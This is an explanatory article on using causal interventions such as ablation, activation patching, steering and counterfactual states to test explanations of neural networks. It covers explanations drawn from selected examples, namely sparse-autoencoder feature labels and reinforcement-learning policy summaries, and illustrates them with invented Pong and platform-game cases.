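# Using causal interventions to test explanations built from selected examples

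## Explanations built from selected examples, and what it means to test them

A causal intervention on a neural network is a deliberate change to part of the network, or to the environment in which it acts, made to see what else changes. Researchers use interventions to check explanations that began as impressions from examples. These checks matter because training produces a network's behaviour without explaining it. Engineers choose the training procedure, which sets the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, and nobody has written down what those weights do together.

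People therefore rely on examples. Someone who studies a language model collects the texts to which one part of the network responds most strongly, and guesses what that part represents. Someone who studies a game-playing agent watches a few clips of its play and guesses the rule behind its moves. In both cases, a selection procedure picked the examples, and the guess also covers cases that were not picked.

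### Features and their labels

When a network processes an input, each layer turns one list of numbers into the next. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. Each entry in a layer's list belongs to one *neuron*, and the whole list is a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. A *feature* is a neuron, or a direction in this space, that a researcher proposes as one unit of what the network represents.

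Single neurons make awkward units, because many of them respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace this partly to superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. The usual remedy is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) brought the idea to language models from an older field, sparse dictionary learning. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoder and the decoder as

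$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies $\sigma$, a function such as ReLU that sets negative numbers to zero. The result, $f(x)$, has $m$ entries, one per feature, with $m$ much larger than $n$. Most of them are zero for any given input. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its entry in $f(x)$, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. So each column is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ measures how active that feature is. Training minimises

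$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises total feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and aimed for 80 or 160 of them to be active at a time. (Their own version penalises the number of active features directly.)

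Nothing in this objective refers to meaning, so the features have no names after training. A common way to name a feature is to run the network on a large dataset, record how active the feature is on each input, and keep the few inputs with the highest values, called its *top-activating examples*. A person or a language model then looks for what these examples share and writes a short label. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes this procedure for a vision model, where an "explainer" model receives a prompt and the top images, sometimes with the patches where the feature is inactive masked out. Automated labelling makes it feasible to label very large numbers of features or neurons. Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL.

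*SAGE* (2025), a system for labelling SAE features, explains a feature by describing the input patterns that activate it. Such a label covers only the input side. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to how the model expresses that concept. By their standard, an SAE direction with a convincing label is still only a candidate feature.

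### Policies and their summaries

The other family of explanations concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as one position in a game, and chooses an *action*. The environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's *policy* $\pi$, here a neural network, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less.

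No one can inspect a policy in every state, so researchers show people a *policy summary*: a small set of states or clips that they select to convey how the agent behaves. The best-known selection method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. They define a summary as $k$ trajectories, each a run of $l$ consecutive states with the action that the agent took in each. The budget $k$ is fixed in advance, since it limits how much a person has to watch. To fill it, the algorithm scores every state by its importance:

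$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A state scores high if the worst available action would cost the agent a lot compared with the best one. With the settings that Amir and Amir used for agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and keep its 40 most recent states and actions in a rolling buffer.
2. Compute $I(s)$ for each new state.
3. Ignore the state if the algorithm picked the key state of another clip within the last 50 states. This keeps clips from overlapping.
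4. Otherwise, start a new clip if the summary holds fewer than five, or if $I(s)$ exceeds the lowest importance in the summary. In the second case, drop the clip with that lowest score.
5. Wait for ten more states, then save the buffer as the clip. The viewer sees the run-up, the key state and what came of it.
6. Continue until the agent has finished 50 simulated games.

The most important moments of a game often resemble one another, so the five clips may all show nearly the same scene. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the comparison in step 4. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important but different scene can therefore stay in the summary.

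Later work has also adjusted the score. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the original formula for a driving simulator but used the gap between the best and second-best actions for Pac-Man. Amir and Amir themselves point out a weakness in the original formula that is one reason to want an alternative. When many actions are available, some will be terrible in almost any state, and an agent would never consider them.

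The other common selection rule picks *critical states*, where the agent's choice of action matters a great deal. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) give two definitions in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. Under the first, a state is critical if the policy's choice of action has low entropy, meaning that the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. Under the second, a state is critical if the best Q-value exceeds the *average* Q-value by more than a threshold. They found the second more reliable in practice. They wanted to help people decide whether to deploy a robot and when to take control from it.

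Summaries do help with some tasks. In the experiments by Amir and Amir, participants picked the better of two Pac-Man agents more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching randomly chosen ones. But choosing the better player is easier than predicting what a player will do in a new situation. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) also note in *SySLLM* that people's reading of a policy depends heavily on which examples they see.

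### An invented example

In the video game Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. In this example, an agent controls the right-hand paddle. It can move up, stay or move down, and it receives +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. The Q-values below are made up.

| State | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Max − min | Max − mean |
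|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ball has just left the agent's paddle and flies towards the opponent | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| B: the ball is about to arrive, slightly above the agent's paddle | 0.70 | −0.55 | −0.80 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

In state A the agent has plenty of time, so its next action matters little ($I(A) = 0.64 - 0.61 = 0.03$). In state B only one action saves the point ($I(B) = 0.70 - (-0.80) = 1.50$). HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state rule in the last column both strongly favor B. Human judgments were similar in the critical-states study by Huang and colleagues, where participants shown six Pong positions agreed that only the two with the ball close to the paddle were critical.

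The summary of this agent will consist largely of scenes like B, in which the paddle moves to meet the incoming ball and sends it back. Several rules fit these clips. A viewer will almost certainly conclude that *the paddle follows the ball*, but the paddle may instead go to the height at which the ball is due to arrive, which at close range is nearly the ball's own height. If the opponent also tracks the ball well, the agent may even be copying the height of the opponent's paddle. These rules give different paddle positions mainly in states that score low and so rarely become the key state of a clip.

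Now suppose a researcher finds a feature in the agent's network and collects its top-activating frames. All of them show the ball just in front of the agent's paddle. The natural label is *this feature represents the ball*, but again other explanations fit the same frames. The feature might respond to the ball only when it is near, or to the threat of losing a point. It might also be tied to the action, activating whenever the network is about to move the paddle up.

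### Three kinds of claim

The two conclusions in italics sound alike, and people easily confuse them. It helps to distinguish three kinds of claim that they mix together.

An *activation claim* is about when a feature is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audits GPT-4's labels of GPT-2 XL neurons and uses a strict version of this claim, in which the neuron is active on all the inputs that the label describes and on no others. A label can therefore fail in two ways. In Pong, a feature labeled as detecting the ball might be inactive when the ball is on the screen, or active when it is not. Checking this takes more inputs, chosen so that either failure could show up, but does not require altering the network.

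An *effect claim* is a claim that the feature influences the output, here that the paddle moves as it does partly because of the feature's value. A true activation claim does not imply a true effect claim, because the feature could track the ball's position perfectly without any later layer using it.

A *behaviour claim*, such as "the paddle follows the ball", is about how the agent will act in states the viewer has not seen. This claim can be true whatever the feature does, since the network may track the ball in some other way, and it can be false even if the feature detects the ball perfectly.

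The gap between activation claims and effect claims reflects the distinction between information that a network *encodes* and information that it *uses*. A network encodes a piece of information if someone can read it off the activations, typically with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. It uses the information if its output depends on it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed how much the two can differ. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the final representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a probe for the property, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.

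A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Yet after Elazar and colleagues removed this information, BERT predicted words as well as before, at about 94%. Detailed part-of-speech information was just as easy to read, with 90% probe accuracy, but deleting it cut word prediction from 94% to 12%. Not all of that drop reflects use of the property, because deleting the same number of random directions, as a control for the size of the change, still lowered accuracy to 56%.

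The conclusion "not used" needs care as well. The phrase boundaries had no measurable effect from that point in the network onwards, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. The test can also be too narrow. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a probe identified with 100% accuracy which task a language model had picked up from the examples in its prompt, but changing the activations at any single position never transferred the task. The task transferred only when the activations at nearly all the positions were changed together.

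### What an intervention is

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition of *intervention* that covers all of these experiments. It treats a network as a set of variables, each with a *mechanism*, a function that computes its value from those of other variables. A neuron's mechanism is its weighted sum and nonlinearity. In the simplest kind of intervention, the researcher replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. The downstream variables are then recomputed from the new value, and any change in the output is an effect of the replacement.

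Each SAE feature is spread over many neurons that it shares with other features, so fixing those neurons would overwrite the other features too. Geiger and colleagues therefore also allow interventions that modify the existing mechanism, such as computing the usual activations and then changing them along a single direction.

Observing more frames of normal play cannot replace an intervention, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed. During normal play, the ball's height, the position of the opponent's paddle and the agent's next move vary together, so a feature that tracks one of them will appear to track the others.

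Three of the four tests change the inside of the network while the input stays the same, and they address effect claims. *Ablation* removes the feature or replaces its value with an uninformative one. If the paddle then misses balls it used to reach, the behaviour depended on the feature, so the feature was *necessary*. *Activation patching* replaces the feature's value on one input with its value on another. For example, an experimenter could take the value from a frame where the ball is high, insert it when the ball is low, and check whether the paddle goes up. The result is evidence about what information the feature passes on. *Steering* adds the feature's direction to the activations, or holds the feature at a chosen value, to test whether that alone is *sufficient* to produce the movement.

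Claims about behaviour need the remaining test, a *counterfactual state*, in which the researcher changes one chosen thing in the game and leaves the network alone. To find out whether the agent's paddle follows the ball or the opponent, the researcher can move the opponent's paddle, keep the ball where it is, and watch what the agent does.

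## What the selection of examples can hide

The ten inputs that activate a feature most come from a single dataset and from the top of the feature's activation range. Either restriction can produce a clear pattern that disappears in other datasets or at weaker activations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documented the effect of the dataset two years before researchers began to train SAEs on language models.

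### One neuron, a different pattern in each dataset

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a sample of online novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

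To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from these three datasets and a fourth, a random sample of Wikipedia. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 activations from BERT's final layer, which users often treat as a summary of the whole sentence. For a given neuron, they kept the ten sentences from one dataset with the highest activations. They did the same for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons with arbitrary weights. Two annotators then judged each set of ten. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or a random draw.

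| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The top sentences for random directions looked just as coherent as those for neurons, even though nobody expects an arbitrary mixture of neurons to represent a concept. So a coherent set of top examples is very weak evidence that a direction is a real unit of the network. The same doubt has come up for SAEs. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability scores.

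Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in Quora therefore come from a different neighbourhood than those in the novels. The annotators also contributed, as some found patterns in fewer than 60% of the sets they saw and others in about 90%.

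Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four datasets. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so the 1.9% is a real effect. But most trends found in one dataset did not hold across the others, and the researchers advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

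### The skew from taking extremes

Top examples are also restricted to the extreme end of the activation range, and more data does not fix this. The highest activations occur where everything that raises the activation is present at once, so an object that adds only a little to a feature's activation can still appear in nearly all of the top examples.

In an invented example, an agent that plays a platform game has a feature whose activation rises by 5 when the screen shows a platform and by 1 when it shows a saw (an obstacle). Of 10,000 frames, 40% contain a platform and 10% contain a saw, independently of each other.

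| Frame contains | Frames | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and saw | 400 | 6 |
| Platform only | 3,600 | 5 |
| Saw only | 600 | 1 |
| Neither | 5,400 | 0 |

The top ten frames all come from the first row, so they all contain a saw. Someone who labels the feature from these frames may well write "saws" or "saws near platforms". But platforms account for 20,000 of the 21,000 units of activation in the whole dataset, and 90% of the frames with a value of 5 or more contain no saw.

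The skew remains when the values vary randomly. If we add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each frame's value, the tenth-highest value will be about 6.6. To reach the top ten, a frame with only a platform would need a value more than five standard deviations above the average for such frames. Even with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the saw's effect, about seven of the top ten frames would contain a saw, compared with one in ten of all frames with platforms.

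*Understanding RL Vision* studies an agent that plays the game CoinRun. One of the agent's features has the label "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of the examples shown for it contain buzzsaws, but the feature is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

The invented case has two simple remedies. One is to sample from the whole range of activations. Among ten random frames on which the feature is active at all, about eight would show a platform and no saw. The other is to edit a top frame. Deleting the saw lowers the activation from 6 to 5, while deleting the platform lowers it from 6 to 1.

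Sampling active frames still leaves out inputs on which a feature should be active but isn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such inputs using an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a second language model fifteen passages that activate it and asked for ten similar new ones. They left out the feature's label so that a bad label could not cause a failure. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it.

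Most of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 were not, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. Human raters confirmed that the new passages were seldom at fault. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, and said the same of 83% of actual examples. Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled, possibly the simpler ones, so the problem may be more common in the SAE as a whole.

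These biases remain when labeling is automated. Language models now write most feature labels and also score them, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that there is no ground truth to check either step against. Their system compares labels from three explainers and scores from three metrics, and leaves the final judgment to a person. They acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias. In the platform game, three explainers that see the same ten frames could easily agree on "saws".

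### Testing a label by editing the input

If top examples show people what activates a feature, people who have seen them should be able to predict how editing the input changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on units of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different part of each with an average-coloured square. One placement lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

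Some participants first saw nine reference images for the unit. These were either the photographs that activated it most or synthetic images, which an optimiser produces by adjusting the pixels to maximise the unit's activation. Many researchers expected the synthetic images to be better, since photographs also contain features that don't activate the unit but appear alongside those that do. For example, photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, but an optimiser can in principle draw the eye alone.

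Guessing gives 50%. Participants scored 60% without reference images and 66–67% with them, whether the images were photographs or synthetic, so the examples raised scores by six or seven percentage points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, a rule that ignores the unit, scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants, so lack of effort does not explain the result. However, the square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Scores also varied a lot between units, and people did very well on a few.

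*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) examines sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of the kind that earlier studies had called "reasoning features". Those studies compared text in which a model reasons step by step with other text, and picked the features whose activation differed most. But step-by-step reasoning also has its own vocabulary, with words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects one of these words would easily be selected.

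Ma and colleagues selected 100 features in the same way for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They measured the change with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. In their main experiments, 45–90% of the features in a set became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low threshold. For a large effect, 0.8 or more, the range was 23–66%.

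The features that did not respond to inserted words went through a harder test. The language model Gemini 3 Pro studied a feature's top examples, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- *Text with the pattern and no reasoning.* This counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
- *Top examples rewritten to keep their meaning and reasoning but change the wording.* These counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

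Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

A small calculation by Ma and colleagues suggests why an SAE might prefer such cues. Suppose the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

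where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue word and $g$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread evenly over many other directions. Suppose also that the SAE already has a feature for every one of these directions, all at right angles. The best sparse code then takes the component $x_i$ of $h$ along each direction and shrinks it:

$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

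Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions, the cue's component shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The rest of the reasoning has the same overall size, but its components are typically about 0.1 each. Any component below 0.2 becomes zero, so the rest of the reasoning keeps only about 1% of its squared length. This is an idealised model of one step, and a real SAE could learn other directions, but it shows how a penalty on activity can favour a simple cue over the richer process that comes with it.

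The procedure behind the count of zero out of 248 searches for failures until it has enough of them. The count therefore shows that the label "reasoning" is wrong as an exact description, but not how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the model represents reasoning across many features at once, in which case no single feature could pass.

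All of these edits test activation claims. They cannot settle an effect claim, because inserting "wait" into a text changes the activations of thousands of features besides the one being studied, and any of these changes may affect the model's output. The audit of GPT-4's neuron labels therefore tested effects separately from activations.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment, in which they amplified three of their candidate features, one at a time, while a model answered the GPQA benchmark's science questions. Amplifying one of the features cut accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. A feature can evidently fail as a detector of reasoning and still affect the answers when amplified, although such strong amplification may simply disrupt the model.

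### Different agents, similar summaries

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* also raises the problem that even an accurate label may fit many other features, and so fail to identify the one it was written for. Policy summaries have the same weakness. For example, several different rules fit the Pong clips.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) explains why this is likely to happen with HIGHLIGHTS. Two competent agents tend to agree on which states are important and to choose the same action there, because it is the right one. Their differences lie in the states that HIGHLIGHTS leaves out.

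Amitai and Amir's alternative selects states where two agents would act differently. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and in every state the algorithm also checks what the other agent would do. When their actions differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps and the algorithm records where it ends up. The game then returns to the point of disagreement and the leader continues playing. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game come up.

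Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks each disagreement by its consequences:

$$\text{Im} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Here $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the leader and the other agent have reached after the same number of steps. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest Q-values there, rescaled to make the agents comparable. A disagreement ranks high if both agents assign a high value to one outcome and a low value to the other.

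In the first user study, 74 people compared agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average and the other two about 50,000 and 55,000. People who watched separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries often failed to pick the better agent of a pair. Some called the best agent indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who watched the disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. The two groups were about equally confident, so the HIGHLIGHTS group apparently didn't notice that their summaries left out useful information.

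The second study, on highway driving, had less clear results. Disagreement summaries were significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents, but Amitai and Amir attribute most of that difference to chance. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of an agent trained to keep its distance from other cars happened to show it only in the bottom lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane. Each summary had only five clips, so a coincidence could look like a pattern. The disagreement clips for the other pair had a similar flaw, because one car happened to be in an empty lane, which made it seem careless about distance.

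### What the viewer adds

A summary of an agent's behavior shows only a handful of states, so the viewer has to predict what the agent would do in the others. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ways of making these predictions. The viewer can *imitate*, by assuming that the agent will do what it did in the most similar state shown, or *infer a goal* and work out which action would serve it. An algorithm can choose which states to show to suit either method.

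On the states that Lage and colleagues later used to test people, a simulated viewer correctly predicted 67–100% of the agent's actions if the summary suited the viewer's method of predicting them, and 11–33% if it did not.

They then showed summaries to 147 people and asked each to predict nine actions. In one task, a simulation of HIV treatment with disguised names, the agent decides which drugs to give. For this task, 78% of the participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test. Those whose summary suited imitation got 45% right and the others got 33%, with chance at 25%.

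In the other task, an agent moved across a grid of coloured squares. More people inferred a goal in this task, for example that the agent was heading for blue squares, and scores were about the same for both types of summary (38% and 37%, with chance at 20%). The method people used seemed to matter more, since those who described inferring a goal averaged 66% and those who described imitation averaged 27%. But people chose their own method, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Either way, viewers of the same clips reached different conclusions about the agent's policy.

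*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could predict an agent's behavior in a situation that ordinary clips never show. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. Participants watched ten clips, then saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. Ten people saw randomly chosen clips, ten saw critical states, and ten saw clips in which another program had steered the agent to an arbitrary reachable place before handing back control.

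| Clips shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random | 4% |
| Critical states | 14.6% |
| Starting from arbitrary places | 36.4% |
| *Guessing* | *33.3%* |

The first two groups did far worse than if they had simply guessed. The clips from the usual starting room had shown the agent succeeding, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The more varied clips corrected this mistake, but people learned little else from them. In a second task, where people only had to say whether the agent would succeed from a given state, they scored 63–69% with the three kinds of clips, with no significant difference between them.

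## Ablation as a test of whether behaviour depends on a feature

Whether the network needs a feature is an effect claim, which edits to the input cannot settle. Ablation tests it in five steps:

1. *Choose the feature and the inputs.* The feature has to be active on the inputs, or removing it changes nothing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests a feature of an image model only if it is active on at least eight images in each of two sets.
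2. *Choose a replacement value.* A neuron has no "off" setting, so some other number has to take the place of its usual value.
3. *Rerun the network from that point*, so that later layers work with the new value.
4. *Measure the change*, both in the behaviour that the label concerns and in other behaviour.
5. *Compare it with a matched control*, a change of the same size to a random or unrelated target.

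Researchers can also build an ablation into the weights, as in the edit that blinded a CoinRun agent to one kind of obstacle.

### The replacement value

For an input $u$, let $a(u)$ be the feature's usual value, $M(u)$ the network's output, and $M(u,v)$ its output when the feature has the value $v$ instead. The measured effect is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M(u,v),\,M(u)\big)\big]$$

where $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare three common choices of $v$ with a fourth that they propose:

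| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | $v = 0$ |
| Mean | $v = \mathbb{E}[a(u')]$, the feature's average value |
| Resampled | $v = a(u')$, its value on a randomly drawn input $u'$ |
| Optimised | $v = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}[L(M(u,c), M(u))]$, the constant that does the least damage |

Suppose a feature in the Pong agent gives the height at which the ball will arrive, and later layers send the paddle there. Four frames are equally common, and the feature's values on them are 3, 4, 4 and 9. The effect of an ablation is the average distance between where the paddle goes and where it would have gone without the ablation.

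| Method | Value used | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (3 + 4 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 5 |
| Mean | 5 | (2 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2 |
| Resampled | 3, 4, 4 or 9 | (2 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 4) / 4 = 2.25 |
| Optimised | 4 | (1 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.5 |

All four methods remove everything the feature carried about the current frame, yet the largest effect is more than three times the smallest. Li and Janson explain such differences by distinguishing *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, from *spoofing*, the insertion of false information. Setting the feature to zero makes the later layers behave as if the ball were about to reach the very bottom of the screen, which never happens in these frames.

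The optimised constant minimises spoofing but may not eliminate it. No other replacement that ignores the current input can have a smaller effect, because the effect of a random replacement is an average over constants (the four numbers in the "resampled" row), and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

Li and Janson compared optimised ablation with the usual methods in GPT-2 small, using sentences where Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives something to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the effect of optimised ablation was 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of that of resampling and 33% of that of mean ablation, so most of the effect measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

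Replacing values with zeros can also understate an ablation's effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that keeps a small set of components and replaces all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled values. Most of what a model's components write at a given position counts against the word the model predicts, and zeros remove those contributions.

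### Removing an SAE feature

Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs. However, the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ only approximates the original activations $x$. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 82% when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and 80% when the feature is also set to zero. Someone comparing 80% with 90% would attribute the full ten-point drop to the feature, when eight of those points come from the SAE's reconstruction error.

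One solution is to use $\hat{x}$ in both runs, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, so that the runs differ only in the feature. The other is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original activations, as in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026):

$$\tilde{x} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i = \big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) + (x - \hat{x})$$

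Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder column. The right-hand side shows that this is the same as removing the feature from the reconstruction and adding the error back. The second method stays closer to the normal network, but the error may still contain part of the concept, which would make the ablation incomplete.

### What the label predicts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) notes that a feature's label leaves its causal role open. A prediction about ablation therefore also assumes that the network uses the feature for what it detects. Under that assumption, removing the feature should harm behaviour that involves the labelled concept and leave other behaviour mostly intact. If the Pong agent freezes in a corner whatever is on the screen once its ball feature is removed, the ablation has not confirmed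 the label.

The measure should capture the whole behaviour, because removing one feature can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed SAE features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features produced changes in a consistent direction when removed. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt will support different words in different prompts. Someone who tracked only one word's score could easily miss the feature's role, which measuring copying accuracy would reveal.

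### When removal changes little

If the paddle still hits the ball, the agent may not use the feature, or it may have another way to find the ball. Later layers can also make up for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by first removing the main components, then testing which others have become important.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair need not involve any reaction to the damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's signal on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at $-1$ it has its value for the opposite version of the statement, and at 0 it sits halfway between.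 Within this range, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 52 had a clearly negative slope $\gamma_r$, meaning they opposed the core's signal even in the intact model. Their opposition weakens as the signal does. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core's signal, one such neuron in Gemma went from lowering the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Someone who saw only the ablated model might conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the ablation.

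On this account, a small net change correctly indicates whether the verdict depends on the core, but it is a poor measure of how much the core contributes. The evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single word, so it does not rule out other kinds of self-repair elsewhere.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching, which inserts a feature's value from another input, can give the opposite answer to ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which several components, or *carriers*, each add something to a score. The sign of the score decides which of two branches, A or B, the network follows. Carrier $i$ has the value $\alpha_i$ and the weight $\beta_i$. On an input that normally leads to branch B, the two interventions change the score by

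$$\text{patching from A: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

Patching measures the *contrast* between the two inputs, while ablation measures the carrier's *level* on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

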